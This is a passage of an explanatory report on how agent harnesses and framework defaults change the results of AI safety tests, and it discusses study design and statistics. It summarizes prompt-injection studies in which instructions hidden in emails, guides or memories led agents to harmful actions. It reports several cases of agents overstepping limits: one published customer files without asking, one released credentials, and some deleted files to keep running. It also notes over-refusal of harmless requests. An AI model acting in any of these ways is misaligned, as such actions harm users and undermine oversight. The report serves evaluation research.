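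harness share = SS(harness) / [SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(pairing) + SS(repeats)]

SS stands for "sum of squares". The harness share is 400 / 1,400, or 29%, compared with 64% for the model and 7% for the pairing. The repeats term is missing because the table has only one score per cell. To estimate it, a researcher has to run each pair several times and measure how much its scores vary. Without repeats, chance differences get mixed into the other terms, especially the pairing.

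### 60,112 answers from six models

One large controlled test found very little average effect from two of its three harnesses. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models in four ways and analyzed 60,112 scored answers. One way was a direct call to the model. The others were:

- ReAct, a loop in which the model can reason and call tools before it answers.
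- A critic design, in which a second call to the same model reviews the first answer and the model may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which one call splits the question into parts, separate worker calls answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and refusals. A model loses points on the refusal test both for answering dangerous requests and for refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance, including a rule that scores within 2 percentage points of each other would count as practically equivalent.

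With a direct call, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the equivalence margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was also one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered the share by 5.6 points when that model's results were excluded.

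These averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows the change from a direct call in percentage points:

| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

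On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of cases with a direct call but fell to 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models with sycophancy results was 0.4 points, so a developer who relied on it would have badly misjudged both models.

The near-zero result for ReAct is weaker evidence than it looks. The harness called the model again only if the model had requested a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with records. The other three quarters were essentially single calls with a longer prompt. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question, so no agent could take actions such as refunding a flight or deleting a file.

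Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in the answers, the model 1.5% and the harness 0.5%. Another 77.6% was variation among individual answers within the same combination of benchmark, model and harness.

The benchmark's 15.1% largely reflects that some tests are much harder than others. With a direct call, models passed 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. Developers can't choose between bias and sycophancy the way they choose between harnesses, so the 15.1% shouldn't be taken as evidence that harnesses are unimportant.

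The 0.5% also covers only the harness's average effect, in which gains on one benchmark cancel losses on another. Map-reduce lowered the score on misconceptions by 19.3 points but raised the score on refusals by 8.4. Gringras attributes another 1.5% of the variation to differences in the harness's effect between benchmarks, and 0.5% to differences in its effect between models.

The gain on refusals may not be a gain in safety, either. Three quarters of the refusal questions were harmless requests that the model should answer, so a harness that makes a model refuse less will usually raise its score. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

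### How answer options got lost

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce gave each worker only part of the question, usually without the answer options. In a sample of recorded calls, 75 of the 150 questions entering the first step contained answer options. The options reached none of the 150 first workers, three of the 148 second workers and five of the 125 third workers. The final call received the original question with its options and had to choose one based on the workers' answers, although almost none of the workers had received the options.

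In a bias question, for example, a passage might mention two people without indicating which of them did something. The safe choice is the option that the answer can't be determined from the passage. A worker without that option may name one of the two people anyway, and the final call may then pick that person. On these ambiguous questions, DeepSeek's share of biased choices rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

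To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker, together with an instruction to consider them. Five models each answered the same 200 questions:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
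| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore explain a large part of the fall for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Gringras didn't test the new instruction separately from the options, so it may have helped too.

Map-reduce turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, but that change can't fully explain the fall in scores. When Gringras compared the two formats directly, open-ended answers scored higher on bias (by 4.8 points), misconceptions (5.7) and sycophancy (19.6). Part of those gaps may come from the grading, because a language model graded the open-ended answers while software matched the multiple-choice ones to a key. Still, the gaps are in the wrong direction to explain the fall. The damage more likely occurs when the final call has to fit the workers' answers to options the workers didn't consider.

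This is the same kind of loss as when a handoff omits a failed identity check. A small pilot with a LangChain version of map-reduce supports that reading. Its workers received the original question, and DeepSeek's score on 50 bias questions fell by 4 points, versus 28 points on the same questions in Gringras's version.

The wording of a harness's instructions can matter as much as its structure. In another experiment, Gringras ran questions through a chain of four calls and changed only the instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy on the bias questions stayed within 4 points of a direct call for every model. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy was 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 (Mistral) points below the direct call, mostly because models began to answer "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Instructions to check aggressively for misconceptions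 raised accuracy on the misconception questions for all six models. A framework that adds its own default instructions to every call could therefore raise or lower a score, even if the number of agents and what they can do stay the same.

Scoring software can also create a difference between frameworks. In the pilot, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK appeared to score 48 points apart on factual knowledge questions. The scoring code looked for a single capital letter and mistook the word "I", as in "I can determine that", for an answer. The Agents SDK setup tended to produce long replies and the CrewAI setup single letters, so the error affected their scores very differently. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

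### When agents can act

Harness effects can be much larger when an agent uses tools and someone tries to misdirect it. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent had to process, such as a setup guide, an email or a stored memory. The agents worked in a sandbox with simulated services, and the researchers ran every task three times. Four models ran under all three harnesses. The table shows attack success rates, with the standard deviation across the three repeats in brackets:

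| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% (3.7) | 37.3% (2.1) | 65.4% (3.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% (3.2) | 12.6% (1.6) | 23.8% (2.4) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% (4.5) | 55.2% (3.9) | 65.6% (4.1) |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% (3.7) | 26.8% (4.2) | 14.8% (1.7) |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable under OpenClaw as under Nanobot. The 42-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated runs differed by only a few points. GLM-5.2 also wasn't safer under Nanobot because it did less, since it completed the user's task in 92.9% of runs there and 95.3% under OpenClaw. Doing less is a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek, whose completion rate fell from 94.5% under OpenClaw to 80.0% under Nanobot.

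The model with the lowest attack success rate also varied by harness. It was GLM-5.2 under Nanobot and MiniMax M3 under the other two. In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly changed credentials under OpenClaw but rejected the same request under Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present a text's source and the agent's permissions. They didn't vary those features one at a time, so this remains a hypothesis.

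*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap. It tests coding agents on 212 risky tasks, each with a harmless twin requiring similar work. A risky task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs, which prevents an incapable agent from looking safe. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks under the small Mini-SWE-agent harness and 77.0% under Codex. It passed 96.2% of the twins under both.

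Those percentages count a task as harmful if any of its four runs caused harm. An agent with a 10% chance of causing harm in each independent run would score 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The rates are therefore not comparable with those of Bai and colleagues, who averaged over runs.

One possible cause is a default instruction about when to stop. Codex includes an instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", and Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. In its reasoning, the model identified the exposure of customer data and considered pausing, but concluded that the harness's approval policy and its instruction to work autonomously ruled out asking. The agent published the files in that run, but in another run with the same model and harness, the agent stopped.

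That can't fully explain the result for GLM-5.3, because the other models' harm rates changed much less. Kimi-K3 caused harm on 43.6% of tasks under Codex and 39.6% under Mini-SWE-agent, and Qwen3.8-Max did so on 24.3% and 19.8%. Feng and colleagues also changed the products' default safety settings by turning off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox, then ran both inside containers.

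They conclude that the harness matters more for stronger models, because changing it more often switched individual tasks between harm and no harm for those models. The overall rates give less support. GLM-5.3's rate varied by 48.6 points across harnesses, but the other eight stronger models varied by about 6 to 15 points and the two weak ones by 8 and 11. The weak models caused harm on at least 81% of tasks in every harness, which left little room for a harness to make them worse.

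Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, found much smaller differences between harnesses. They ran five models under four harnesses on the same 328 office-style cases, once each, for 6,560 runs. Their main attack success rate excludes inconclusive runs, as well as safe runs with no evidence that the agent encountered the planted content or defended against it. Averaged over models, the rate ranged from 73.2% with OpenClaw to 78.8% with Codex, and the four harnesses' uncertainty intervals overlapped. Averaged over harnesses, it ranged from 60.2% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 90.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

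GPT-5.5 stayed between 70.7% and 72.0% whichever harness it used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied more, from 82.7% to 93.7%. Where the malicious text appeared often mattered more than either. Across 32 sets of cases with the same task, persuasion method and intended harm, changing its location moved the success rate by an average of 41 points.

Zhou et al. and Bai et al. both tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 under OpenClaw and Hermes, so their results can be roughly compared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less safe under Hermes in both studies. Bai et al. found MiniMax M3 twice as vulnerable under OpenClaw as under Hermes, but Zhou et al. found it slightly less vulnerable under OpenClaw. The studies used different attacks and different software versions (OpenClaw 2026.3.24 and Hermes 0.17.0 in one, OpenClaw 2026.6.9 and Hermes 0.14.0 in the other). A result for a specific model and harness may therefore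 not carry over to another version or another set of attacks.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how Gringras calculated the harness's effect, as a share of the variation among single answers, each either safe or unsafe. Single answers vary so much that even an important difference between harnesses explains little of the total. If 50% of runs cause harm under one harness and 60% under another, the harness explains only 0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45), or about 1% of the variation, but the difference would still matter to anyone running a refund desk.

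The same results give a very different percentage if the calculation uses average scores and considers only the model, the harness and their pairing. The table applies this method to the published figures. For Gringras, the method excludes the variation due to benchmarks and individual answers.

| Study | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | 62% | 19% | 20% |
| Bai and colleagues, four models | 66% | 19% | 16% |
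| Feng and colleagues, seven models | 92% | 1% | 6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 94% | 3% | 3% |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. By this measure, the harness share is the same in the study with the 0.5% figure and the one with the fourfold gap. For Bai and colleagues, the repeated runs also let us estimate the effect of chance, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in average scores.

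The absolute effects still differ. If the attack results are also treated as single outcomes, the harness explains roughly 3% of the variation in Bai and colleagues' runs, several times the 0.5% in Gringras's. This gap is expected given the tasks. In a question-answering test, the harness has few ways to change the outcome unless it alters the question, as map-reduce did. When an agent uses tools, the harness also sets its permissions, manages its memory, labels outside text and controls whether it continues or stops.

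A share also depends heavily on which models a study includes. The row for Feng and colleagues covers only the seven models that ran under all five harnesses. Their average rates range from 25% to 94%, so the choice of model accounts for most of the variation. Excluding the three least safe models raises the harness share from 1% to 17% and the pairing share from 6% to 31%, although no score has changed. Most of the increase comes from GLM-5.3 alone.

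Results for single pairings, by contrast, can exaggerate the harness's effect. Researchers tend to report the largest gap they find, and with dozens of pairs to choose from, the largest will be far from typical. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the choice of harness made a more than 100-fold difference in one evaluation, but a single evaluation doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Still, for someone deploying GLM-5.3 under Codex, the 77.0% for that pair is more useful than any average.

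### Frameworks with their defaults left in

Most of these harnesses are finished agent products, but *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares LangGraph, LlamaIndex and smolagents, three frameworks that developers build on. The study kept the agents' arrangement, the tools and the limits on each run the same, but left in place each framework's own system prompts, error handling and method of connecting tools. This tests the combined effect of the defaults more directly than the other studies do, although it can't show which default caused a difference.

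Three mid-priced models attempted tasks in six areas, two of which tested resistance to attacks. Across all six, a model's score differed by an average of 12.4 points between its best and worst frameworks, while the gap between the best and worst models within a framework averaged 14.2 points. The models were deliberately close in price and speed, and adding a much weaker or stronger one would probably have widened the gap between models.

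Emde and colleagues emphasize a 30.9-point gap in travel task completion, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4% with smolagents and 59.5% with LlamaIndex. Their security results contain a larger gap of 33.8 points. In travel planning, Gemini 3.0 Flash resisted 93.8% of attacks with LlamaIndex and 60.0% with LangGraph.

| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 60.0% | 93.8% |
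| GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 73.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

LangGraph had the worst result with two models and the best with the third. The pairing of framework and model accounts for 43% of the variation in this table, more than the framework (33%) or the model (24%) alone. Some of that may be chance, since the models ran at a setting that makes their output fairly random and the published table doesn't show how much results varied between repeats. These figures are not enough to conclude that LangGraph is less secure, or that it is safe with Haiku in general.

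One failure arose from the combination of a model and a framework, with neither clearly at fault. The smolagents framework required a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the user to clarify the task. After the five questions the benchmark allowed, the tool returned a "max turns reached" error. The model apparently treated this as a problem with the question, so it rephrased it and tried again, up to 23 times. It often finished the task eventually, but used ten or more times as many tokens as other models. This didn't happen when other models used smolagents or when GPT-5-mini used other frameworks.

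In a comparison of agent frameworks on reasoning tasks, twelve scored within 1.4 points of each other, while others broke down because of problems with memory, retries or stopping. A framework may therefore add almost nothing to a model's ability to reason but still determine whether a run finishes. Similar breakdowns probably explain many of the large gaps in failure rates.

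## How can a change in harm be traced to one default?

The gaps that Emde and colleagues found between LangGraph, LlamaIndex and smolagents could come from any of the frameworks' defaults, or from several acting together. Testing more frameworks wouldn't identify the cause, because each one would add more differences. To find the setting responsible, a researcher has to change one setting at a time within a single framework.

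### What changes along with the framework

Switching harnesses can change several defaults at once, even in a careful comparison. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, the security company Lasso Security gave an attacking agent the same instructions, tool and targets under both LangChain's deepagents, which runs on LangGraph, and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The deepagents harness added 7,041 characters after the researchers' instructions, while the SDK put most of its own guidance into 28,595 characters of tool descriptions. With the model Kimi K2.6, the agent succeeded 22 times under deepagents, averaging 14.3 turns per attack, and once under the SDK, averaging one turn.

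Lasso attributes the difference between deepagents and the SDK to a translation layer rather than to the prompts or a stopping rule. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so other companies' models needed software to convert it. The format of the requests also affected a content filter outside both harnesses. On four missions, the filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks under deepagents and none under the SDK.

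Moving the refund desk from AutoGen to CrewAI would likewise change the built-in prompts, the message format and the handoffs, along with all five defaults. A difference in harm rates could therefore have at least eight causes. Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's higher refusal rate to only one of these, the handoff design.

Whole-framework comparisons are still useful to someone choosing a product. *MedicalHarness* (2026), for example, runs each harness as released and treats its retry and stopping rules as part of what it compares. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, reviewed 226 experiments that compared coding harnesses or their configurations. In 191 of them, at least one comparison changed only the harness. Such a comparison rules out the model as the cause of a difference in results, but the harnesses may still differ in all eight ways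 listed above.

### One setting at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether returning tool errors to the model leads to wrongful refunds in LangGraph. The test could go as follows:

1. Fix the framework release, the dated model version, the prompts, the tools and the scenarios. The release matters even within one product. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, in which the tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000 with the same model and no gain in solved tasks.
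2. Write every setting into the code, including those left at their default values, so that an update can't change them unnoticed.
3. Run every scenario with ToolNode returning execution errors to the model and again with ToolNode raising them. Mix the two versions in random order, so that a change in a hosted model affects both.
4. Check the logs to confirm that the setting took effect. The developer whose deployed LangGraph application kept stopping at 25 steps had set a limit of 100.

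The restoration test by Ying and colleagues is a good model for tracing a change in harm to one default, because they changed only the visibility of the rules and kept the task, tools and time pressure the same.

Changing one named setting can change several things at once. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), changing the agent's set of tools also changed the prompts, file tracking and the automatic checks after edits. The paper acknowledges that the study can't separate these effects.

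### Settings that interact

Varying one setting gives its effect only for the chosen values of the others. Here are invented harm rates for a refund desk whose agent may repeat failed payments:

| | Limit of 10 steps | Limit of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 4% | 6% |
| Retries | 5% | 20% |

A tester who kept the limit at 10 would conclude that retries add one point of harm, but with a limit of 50 they add 14. The 13-point difference between those effects is the interaction. Measuring it requires a factorial design, which runs every combination of the chosen values.

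Ying and colleagues used this design for 1,200 runs, varying time pressure, the visibility of the rules and the availability of a forbidden tool. When the tool was available, harm occurred in 9% of runs with visible rules and 55% with missing rules. Without the tool, the rate was zero whether or not the rules were visible, so testing missing rules only under that condition would have shown no effect. Part of this interaction is built in, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Retries and step limits interact similarly, because an agent can't retry once the step limit has ended the run.

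*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to five features of a research agent, including a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. Extra time helped only if the agent also had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. The study measured scores on scientific tasks, not safety, but a time limit is one of the stopping rules that frameworks set.

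Five settings with two values each give 32 combinations. Baltes and Treude plan to run half of them in a test of five harness features, including a permission gate and a summarization method. One way to choose the half is to keep only the combinations in which an even number of settings differ from the baseline. These 16 runs are enough to estimate each setting's average effect and the interaction of each pair, provided that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. This assumption is needed because, in this half, each pair's interaction can't be separated from the interaction of the other three settings.

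### A shorter run has less time to do harm

If an agent has the same chance *p* of causing harm at every step, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of harm at each step, is 1%, the chance that a run causes harm is 18.2% over 20 steps, 22.2% over 25 and 63.4% over 100. The default limit is 20 in CrewAI and 25 in LangGraph, and AG2 Classic limits consecutive automatic replies to 100. These limits count different things, so the percentages don't predict how the frameworks would compare. They do show that a longer run can more than triple the chance of harm even if the agent behaves the same way at each step.

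The step limit affects the harm rate much less if most runs finish by themselves before reaching it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula for runs that can end in either completion or harm. If each step has a 1% chance of harm and an assumed 10% chance of safe completion, the harm rate is 8.2% with a limit of 20 steps, 8.6% with 25 and 9.1% with 100.

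A crash also shortens a run. In the next example, two refund desks each handle 100 cases that take 25 steps to complete, with the same 1% chance of harm per step. At the second desk, half the runs crash after step 5.

| | No crashes | Half crash early |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any harm | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| Expected harmful actions per 100 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Runs that complete the task | 100% | 50% |

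The second desk looks safer only in the first row. A published result should therefore include harm per run, harm per step and the completion rate.

Harm per step can also mislead on its own. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), adding subagents raised the number of tool calls by 116% with one model and 73% with another. If a refund desk made 116% more calls and the same number of wrongful payments, its harm per call would fall by more than half, even though no customer would be better off. Studies also define a step differently. Bouke found 17 units in 102 agent-safety evaluations, from a tool call to a minute.

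Completion and safety should also be counted together, because a run can complete the task and still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues found that 97% of their unsafe runs completed the task. In *ShellBench* (2026), 40,871 attempts met every correctness criterion, and 11.2% of those failed a safety criterion. When a run doesn't complete the task, the agent may have refused, crashed or run out of steps. In 79 of Bouke's 102 evaluations, the published results don't separate running out of budget from failure.

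### When the risk changes during a run

The constant 1% is a simplification. A constant chance of failure gives an agent a half-life, as Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* At 1% per step, half of all runs would have caused harm by step 69. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that the same steps can become harder in a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps every time. A harm rate measured in 20-step tasks may therefore be wrong for 100-step tasks, even for the first 20 steps.

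Risk can also rise late in a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many happened late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed resources so it could keep running.

A researcher can measure such changes by calculating, at each step, the share of runs still going that cause their first harm there. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) used this method in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* to study when agents claim a reward too early. A run that reaches the step limit without causing harm counts as harmless only up to that point. Bouke adds that the cut-off must be fixed in advance. Crashes don't meet that condition, and the runs that crash may be the ones that were going to cause harm.

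### How many runs are enough?

Suppose one setting produces harm in 10% of runs and another in 20%. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs needed under each setting is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With harm rates of 10% and 20%, *n* is 196, or about 200 runs per setting. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 680, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Rare harms therefore take many runs to study, even if they matter most.

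In a factorial design, every run helps measure the effect of both defaults. With 100 runs for each of the four combinations of retry setting and step limit, a study can compare 200 runs with retries to 200 without, then regroup the same 400 runs to compare 200 at each step limit. Detecting an interaction between the two defaults takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

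### Twenty repeats of one scenario

All these figures assume independent runs, which repeats of the same scenario are not. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Here *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and *r* is the correlation between them. At *r* = 0, a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and at *r* = 1 it adds no information. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information.

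For the 20 repeats of 32 attacks in *SADF*, an assumed *r* of 0.5 gives a design effect of 10.5, so the 640 runs per framework provide about as much information as 61 independent runs. The assumption is plausible, since Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations of 0.304 to 0.774 on a benchmark of agent tasks. Those values would make SADF's 640 runs equivalent to between 94 and 41 independent runs. However, the correlations are for correct answers, and those for attacks may differ. Comparing the frameworks in pairs, as with the help desk, can recover some precision.

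More repeats would hardly help *SADF*. If *r* is 0.5, 32 attacks can't give more information than 64 independent runs, however many times each attack is repeated. The table shows what is needed to match 200 independent runs per setting under the same assumption.

| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 120 | 600 |
| 20 | 105 | 2,100 |

Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend more tasks with fewer repeats when the number of runs is fixed. Repeats also show how consistent the agent is. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of configurations, the agent finished on some runs but not others, and they recommend about five runs of each configuration. They tested only four tasks, so their conclusions are less certain for new tasks.

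This mistake is easy to make when planning a study. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that its original calculation treated repeated pairs as independent, although the study's power depended on its 36 tasks. For one model, the observed effect was 27.6 points, but the study could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more.

### Unequal token budgets

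Two systems can also differ because one is allowed to generate more text. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts. They gave every system the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. At a cap of 1,000, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, and the multi-agent designs averaged 33.3% to 38.8%. The single agent did worse than most of them only at a cap of 100, which left almost no room for reasoning. Many reported advantages of agent teams may therefore come from extra computation.

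An equal token cap doesn't guarantee equal token use. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent running Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 on one set of questions. A design that picks the best of several independent answers used 5,571 and got the same score, 26.3%. A study should therefore report the tokens each system used as well as the cap.

Tran and Kiela didn't test tools or safety, where generating more text could help or hurt. A refund team that generates more text has more chances to notice a missing identity check, but it may also take more steps in which it could pay the wrong person. The length of handoffs can also matter by itself. In *TeamGym* (2026), raising the limit on messages between agents from 32 to 128 tokens increased success on 29 legal problems from 55.3% to 78.6%, and a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

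An unequal token budget confounds a comparison between a single agent and a team, so researchers should also run the comparison with equal budgets. But when they turn on retries in one system, the extra tokens are part of that setting's effect. Capping them would only test whether retries change the harm rate when the agent can't use more tokens.

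## Do published studies say which settings they ran?

To repeat a safety test or trace its result to one default, a researcher needs the values that the original test used. The framework's name isn't enough to identify them, because some releases change a default, though most fix small faults. CrewAI published 22 numbered releases between June 25 and September 9, 2026, so "we used CrewAI" in a paper from that summer could refer to any of them. LangGraph had five releases from November 5 to 20, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

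### Twenty iterations or twenty-five?

CrewAI's *Agents* guide lists a default iteration limit of 20, while codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, lists 25. Codehalwell took every default from an installed copy of CrewAI, the pre-release version 1.14.3a2. The default may have changed between versions, or the official guide may be wrong. For that release, the installed copy is better evidence than the official guide because the software uses the number in its code. Anyone with CrewAI installed can check their own version by creating an agent and printing its limit.

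A researcher who copied the limit from the official guide could therefore misreport their own experiment. The difference matters because five extra steps give the agent more chances to cause harm.

Codehalwell also gives two details about retries that the official table lacks. CrewAI's two default retries apply to "task-level errors", which suggests that a retry may repeat actions that had already succeeded. And if a developer adds a guardrail, a check on the agent's output, a failed check makes the agent run again up to three times by default. At a refund desk, a guardrail that rejects the wording of the closing note might lead to a second payment.

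Even the model can depend on a default. The default is GPT-4 in an older copy of CrewAI's *Overview of an Agent* and gpt-6-luna in the current version. According to the *Agents* guide, CrewAI first looks for a model name in an environment variable, which is stored on the computer and not in the program, so the same code can use different models on two machines. Most papers name their model, but if even one agent in a crew of seven has no explicit model, the paper's description can be wrong.

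### Defaults that changed

Each row of this table shows a change that affects developers who leave the setting alone.

| Release | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.4 | January 2025 | Group chats have no limit on turns. The original design stopped them after ten rounds. |
| LangChain 1.0 pre-release | August 2025 | An error while a LangGraph tool is running ends the run. Previously, the model received the error. |
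| CrewAI 1.14.5 | May 19, 2026 | A new component runs the agent loop. |
| CrewAI 1.15.3 | July 16, 2026 | CrewAI no longer stores tool results for reuse. |
| CrewAI 1.15.9 | July 29, 2026 | CrewAI no longer reports failed tool calls as successes. |
| CrewAI 1.15.29 | After September 9, 2026 | CrewAI summarizes before a request is too long, defers large tool results and stops some repeated tool calls. |

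According to NewReleases' *github crewAIInc/crewAI v0.60.0*, this early CrewAI release changed two safety-relevant defaults, turning summarization on and delegation off. It also slightly changed the built-in prompts, but the release notes don't give enough detail to reconstruct those changes.

The July 16 change shows why it can be hard to predict whether a new default makes a system safer. Suppose the refunder calls the refund tool twice for the same flight, and the first call succeeds. If CrewAI has stored the first result, it can return that result without making a second payment. Under the new default, the tool runs again. But stored results can also cause a double payment. Suppose the refunder looks up the customer's payments, issues a refund that times out, and then repeats the lookup. It may get the old list, conclude that the refund failed and pay again.

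CrewAI release 1.15.29 affects several of the five settings. It stops a task once an agent has made five identical tool calls and received identical results, even if the calls aren't consecutive, and no setting changes this limit. This is weak protection against duplicate refunds, because a tool that paid the customer each time and returned "Refunded" could make five payments before the stop. It can also stop an agent that is carefully checking the status of a pending refund, since the fifth identical answer ends the task. The run then ends with an error, not the "best answer" an agent is forced to give when it reaches its iteration limit, so a tester may count it differently.

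Since the same release, CrewAI has measured each request before sending it and summarized the earlier conversation if the request exceeds 85% of the model's context window, as listed in CrewAI's catalog. For many models missing from the catalog, it assumes a window of 8,192 tokens, which puts the threshold at 6,963. A researcher who tests a new model could therefore get summaries after about 7,000 tokens even if the model accepts a million. If the agent's safety rule is in an early message, the summary may drop it.

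CrewAI also defers any tool result larger than a quarter of the window it uses, or about 1,740 tokens with the fallback figure. The model receives a short preview and has to request the rest in sections. In a test with poisoned documents, an instruction planted deep in a long file might never reach the model, which would lower the attack success rate without making the model better at resisting attacks. CrewAI doesn't defer results when the model requests tools in plain text, so two models in the same test could receive different amounts of the same document.

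With summarization turned off, CrewAI raises SystemExit when a request is too long, and Python's usual catch-all for errors doesn't catch that exception. A script that runs 100 test conversations in sequence could stop at the first one that overflows, leaving the later ones missing. A researcher who reran the batch without that conversation would be leaving out a long run, in which an agent has more opportunities to cause harm.

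### One version number isn't enough

LangGraph's behavior depends on several packages with separate version numbers. For example, the default recursion limit of 25 is in the documentation for langchain-core. According to LangChain, its langchain and deepagents packages accept any 1.x version of langchain-core, so two people with the same version of langchain can have different versions of langchain-core.

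LangGraph's ready-made components also come in a separate package. Releasebot lists a fix in version 1.1.3 of that package, from November 19, 2026, that makes certain changes to the shared state reach the tool. If a developer had used one of those changes to pass the result of a failed identity check to the refund tool, the tool might have run without it in an earlier version. A paper that reports only the main LangGraph version wouldn't show whether its system included the fix.

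"LangGraph's ready-made agent" is ambiguous too. LangChain has deprecated LangGraph's create_react_agent in favor of create_agent, which is in the langchain package and accepts add-ons that can change how the agent handles errors, retries and long conversations.

LangChain's deepagents harness, which runs on LangGraph, changed even more in version 0.7.0. LangChain emptied the harness's base prompt and made its planning tool optional, which cut the model's input on a default turn from 5,395 tokens to 1,895. LangChain found no loss of quality in its own evaluations, though this doesn't show that the agent is equally safe. LangChain's human-approval add-on currently pauses once for a batch of tool calls by default, but LangChain has announced that it plans to make the add-on pause for each call separately in the next major release.

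### What studies report

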